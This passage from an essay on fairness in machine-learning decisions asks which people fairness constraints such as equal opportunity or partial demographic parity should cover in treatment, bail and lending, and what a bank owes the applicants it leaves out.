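The hospital treats patients whose chance is above 50 percent. Patients closest to the cutoff have almost nothing to gain or lose on average, while those with the highest chance have the most at stake. If the hospital had to protect only one part of the range, it should choose the top. Demographic parity could even do harm, because minority patients in the example are more likely to have side effects. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital might have to treat some of them whose chance is below 50 percent, and the drug would make those patients worse off on average.

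Loans are different because the bank sets its cutoff based on its own profit. An applicant with an 89 percent chance of repaying may benefit from a loan as much as one with a 99 percent chance.

### People whose inclusion costs others too much

Leaving some people out of a fairness requirement can also spare others harm. Baumann and Heitz use data on defendants to study pretrial detention. They require parity among people who would not reoffend, and treat differences in how often judges wrongly release people as morally irrelevant. Without a constraint, the model would wrongly detain 35 percent of African American defendants who would not reoffend and 21 percent of white defendants who would not. With parity, the rate is 30 percent for both groups, and accuracy falls only from 66.8 to 66.2 percent.

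The fall in accuracy is small, but accuracy does not measure who is harmed. The share of harmless white defendants in jail rises by 9 percentage points, while the share of harmless African American defendants in jail falls by 5. Philosophers call a related problem the levelling-down objection, which says that equality may be a poor goal if it is achieved by making people worse off.

Preserving accuracy is an awkward reason for exempting top scorers. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, the groups differed most at the top, so exempting top scorers would preserve the most accuracy but also leave the largest disparity in place.

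The bank has a stronger case when people are far below the cutoff, because it expects to lose much more on them than on people it narrowly rejects. But if they have a claim to fair treatment, the expected loss outweighs that claim without removing it. The bank then has a reason for treating them unfairly, but still owes them something.

Dropping people from the constraint is not the only way to limit its cost. The bank can keep everyone and change what it requires. Baumann and colleagues describe several alternatives to equality:

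- Maximin: choose the rule that does the most for the worst-off group.
- Prioritarianism: give gains to the worst-off group more weight, without ignoring the others.
- Sufficientarianism: make sure that every group reaches a minimum level.

They also suggest requiring equality only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without any constraint. In the bail example, the court then could not raise the figure for white defendants above 21 percent. To reach parity, it would have to lower the figure for African Americans to the same level, probably by releasing more people who would reoffend, which would shift the harm from defendants to the public.

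### People who do not complain

He and colleagues defend leaving out very high and very low scorers partly because decisions about them cause little controversy. On Broome's account, a lack of controversy can't by itself justify leaving people out, since a duty to someone doesn't lapse because that person fails to mention it. At most, the lack of controversy is evidence about the other grounds for leaving them out.

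A lack of complaints from top scorers is fairly good evidence that they have no grievance, because they know they got the loan and would probably notice if something were wrong with its terms. It is much weaker evidence for clear rejects, who may not know about an error in their file. To learn whether clear rejects have a grievance, the bank could show a sample of them their files and ask whether the facts are right.

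### Subsets that the model itself defines

Some criteria cover people who could in principle be listed before training, while others cover people the model selects. Predictive parity, for instance, covers only people the bank accepts, because it requires borrowers from each group to repay at the same rate.

| Criterion | People covered | Can training change who they are? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | People who would repay | No |
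| Conditional parity | People who share a factor, such as low debts | No |
| Subgroup fairness | Everyone, in many overlapping subgroups | No |
| Predictive parity | People the bank accepts | Yes |
| Equal improvability | People the bank rejects | Yes |
| Boundary gap | People who score just above the cutoff | Yes |
| Partial demographic parity | People in a range of ranks in their own group | Yes, but not how many there are |

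When training can change who is in the subset, a model can satisfy a fairness constraint by moving people into or out of it. Suppose the bank wants to satisfy equal improvability, and the new model lowers the scores of 37 of B's 40 narrow accepts to just below the cutoff. The bank now rejects 737 people from B, of whom 107, or 14.5 percent, are within reach, the same percentage as for A. Equal improvability holds, but 37 people have lost their loans, and B's acceptance rate has dropped from 30 to 26.3 percent.

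The bank can't use this trick under equal opportunity. The criterion covers all 350 people in group B who would repay, whether or not the bank accepts them, so rejecting any of them lowers the acceptance rate it measures.

There is also a moral problem, because any claim people have to fair treatment should exist before the bank scores them. An applicant should not gain or lose that claim because the bank retrained its model. Under partial demographic parity, for example, retraining could replace 60 of the 250 people from group B in the ranks from 25 to 50 percent. The groups' scores could then match in the new band even if nothing improved for the 60 people who left it.

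A bank can avoid this by fixing the list of people first. It could score a set of past applicants with its present model and list the 140 from A and 110 from B who fall in the two-sided band. It would then require the new model to accept the same share of each group on the list, such as 70 from A and 55 from B. This list would reflect the present model's mistakes, so loan officers should ideally identify the close cases from the files instead, without seeing the scores.

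Fixing thresholds in advance achieves less, because the model still determines who falls on each side. Charpentier and colleagues mention requirements of this kind, such as an equal approval rate at a given cutoff or equal access to the top tenth. One advantage of such requirements over a band is that they count every member of a group as above or below the threshold, so nobody can drop out of the comparison.

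Subsets based on outcomes are hard to use when some outcomes are missing. If the bank fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with its model's predictions, those predictions again determine whom the criterion covers. Eligibility rules are often a safer way to define the subset. A housing programme can check whether an applicant's income is below a legal limit without using the model, but it needs the model's scores to know who is top-ranked.

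### Choosing the subset and answering to those outside it

Baumann and Heitz accept that people in an open society will disagree about who deserves what, and that their procedure can only make this disagreement explicit, not settle it. Someone still has to choose the subset, and the bank is badly placed to do so alone because it bears the cost of covering more people. A regulator could choose it, or the bank could consult applicants, including people it has rejected, since consulting only its customers would leave out everyone below the cutoff.

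Baumann and colleagues refer to John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own position in society. This idea offers a way to check a constraint on borderline cases. A person who knew only that they would apply from group B would have a 63 percent chance of being a clear reject, a 26 percent chance of being a clear accept, and an 11 percent chance of being borderline. They might still agree to the constraint if they believed that small errors were common and large ones rare. If they suspected that errors in credit files pushed many people in B far below the cutoff, they would want protection for clear rejects first.

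What the bank owes the people it leaves out depends on why it leaves them out. If it thinks they have no claim to fair treatment, it should be able to explain why without relying on the score, since the score's fairness is in question. If it thinks the constraint can't affect them, it has to reconsider as soon as it uses the score for anything else, such as setting interest rates. If it leaves them out because of cost, they still have a claim, and the bank should meet it in a cheaper way. It could correct their records, tell them what would bring them close to qualifying for a loan, or have a loan officer read a random sample of their files each year.
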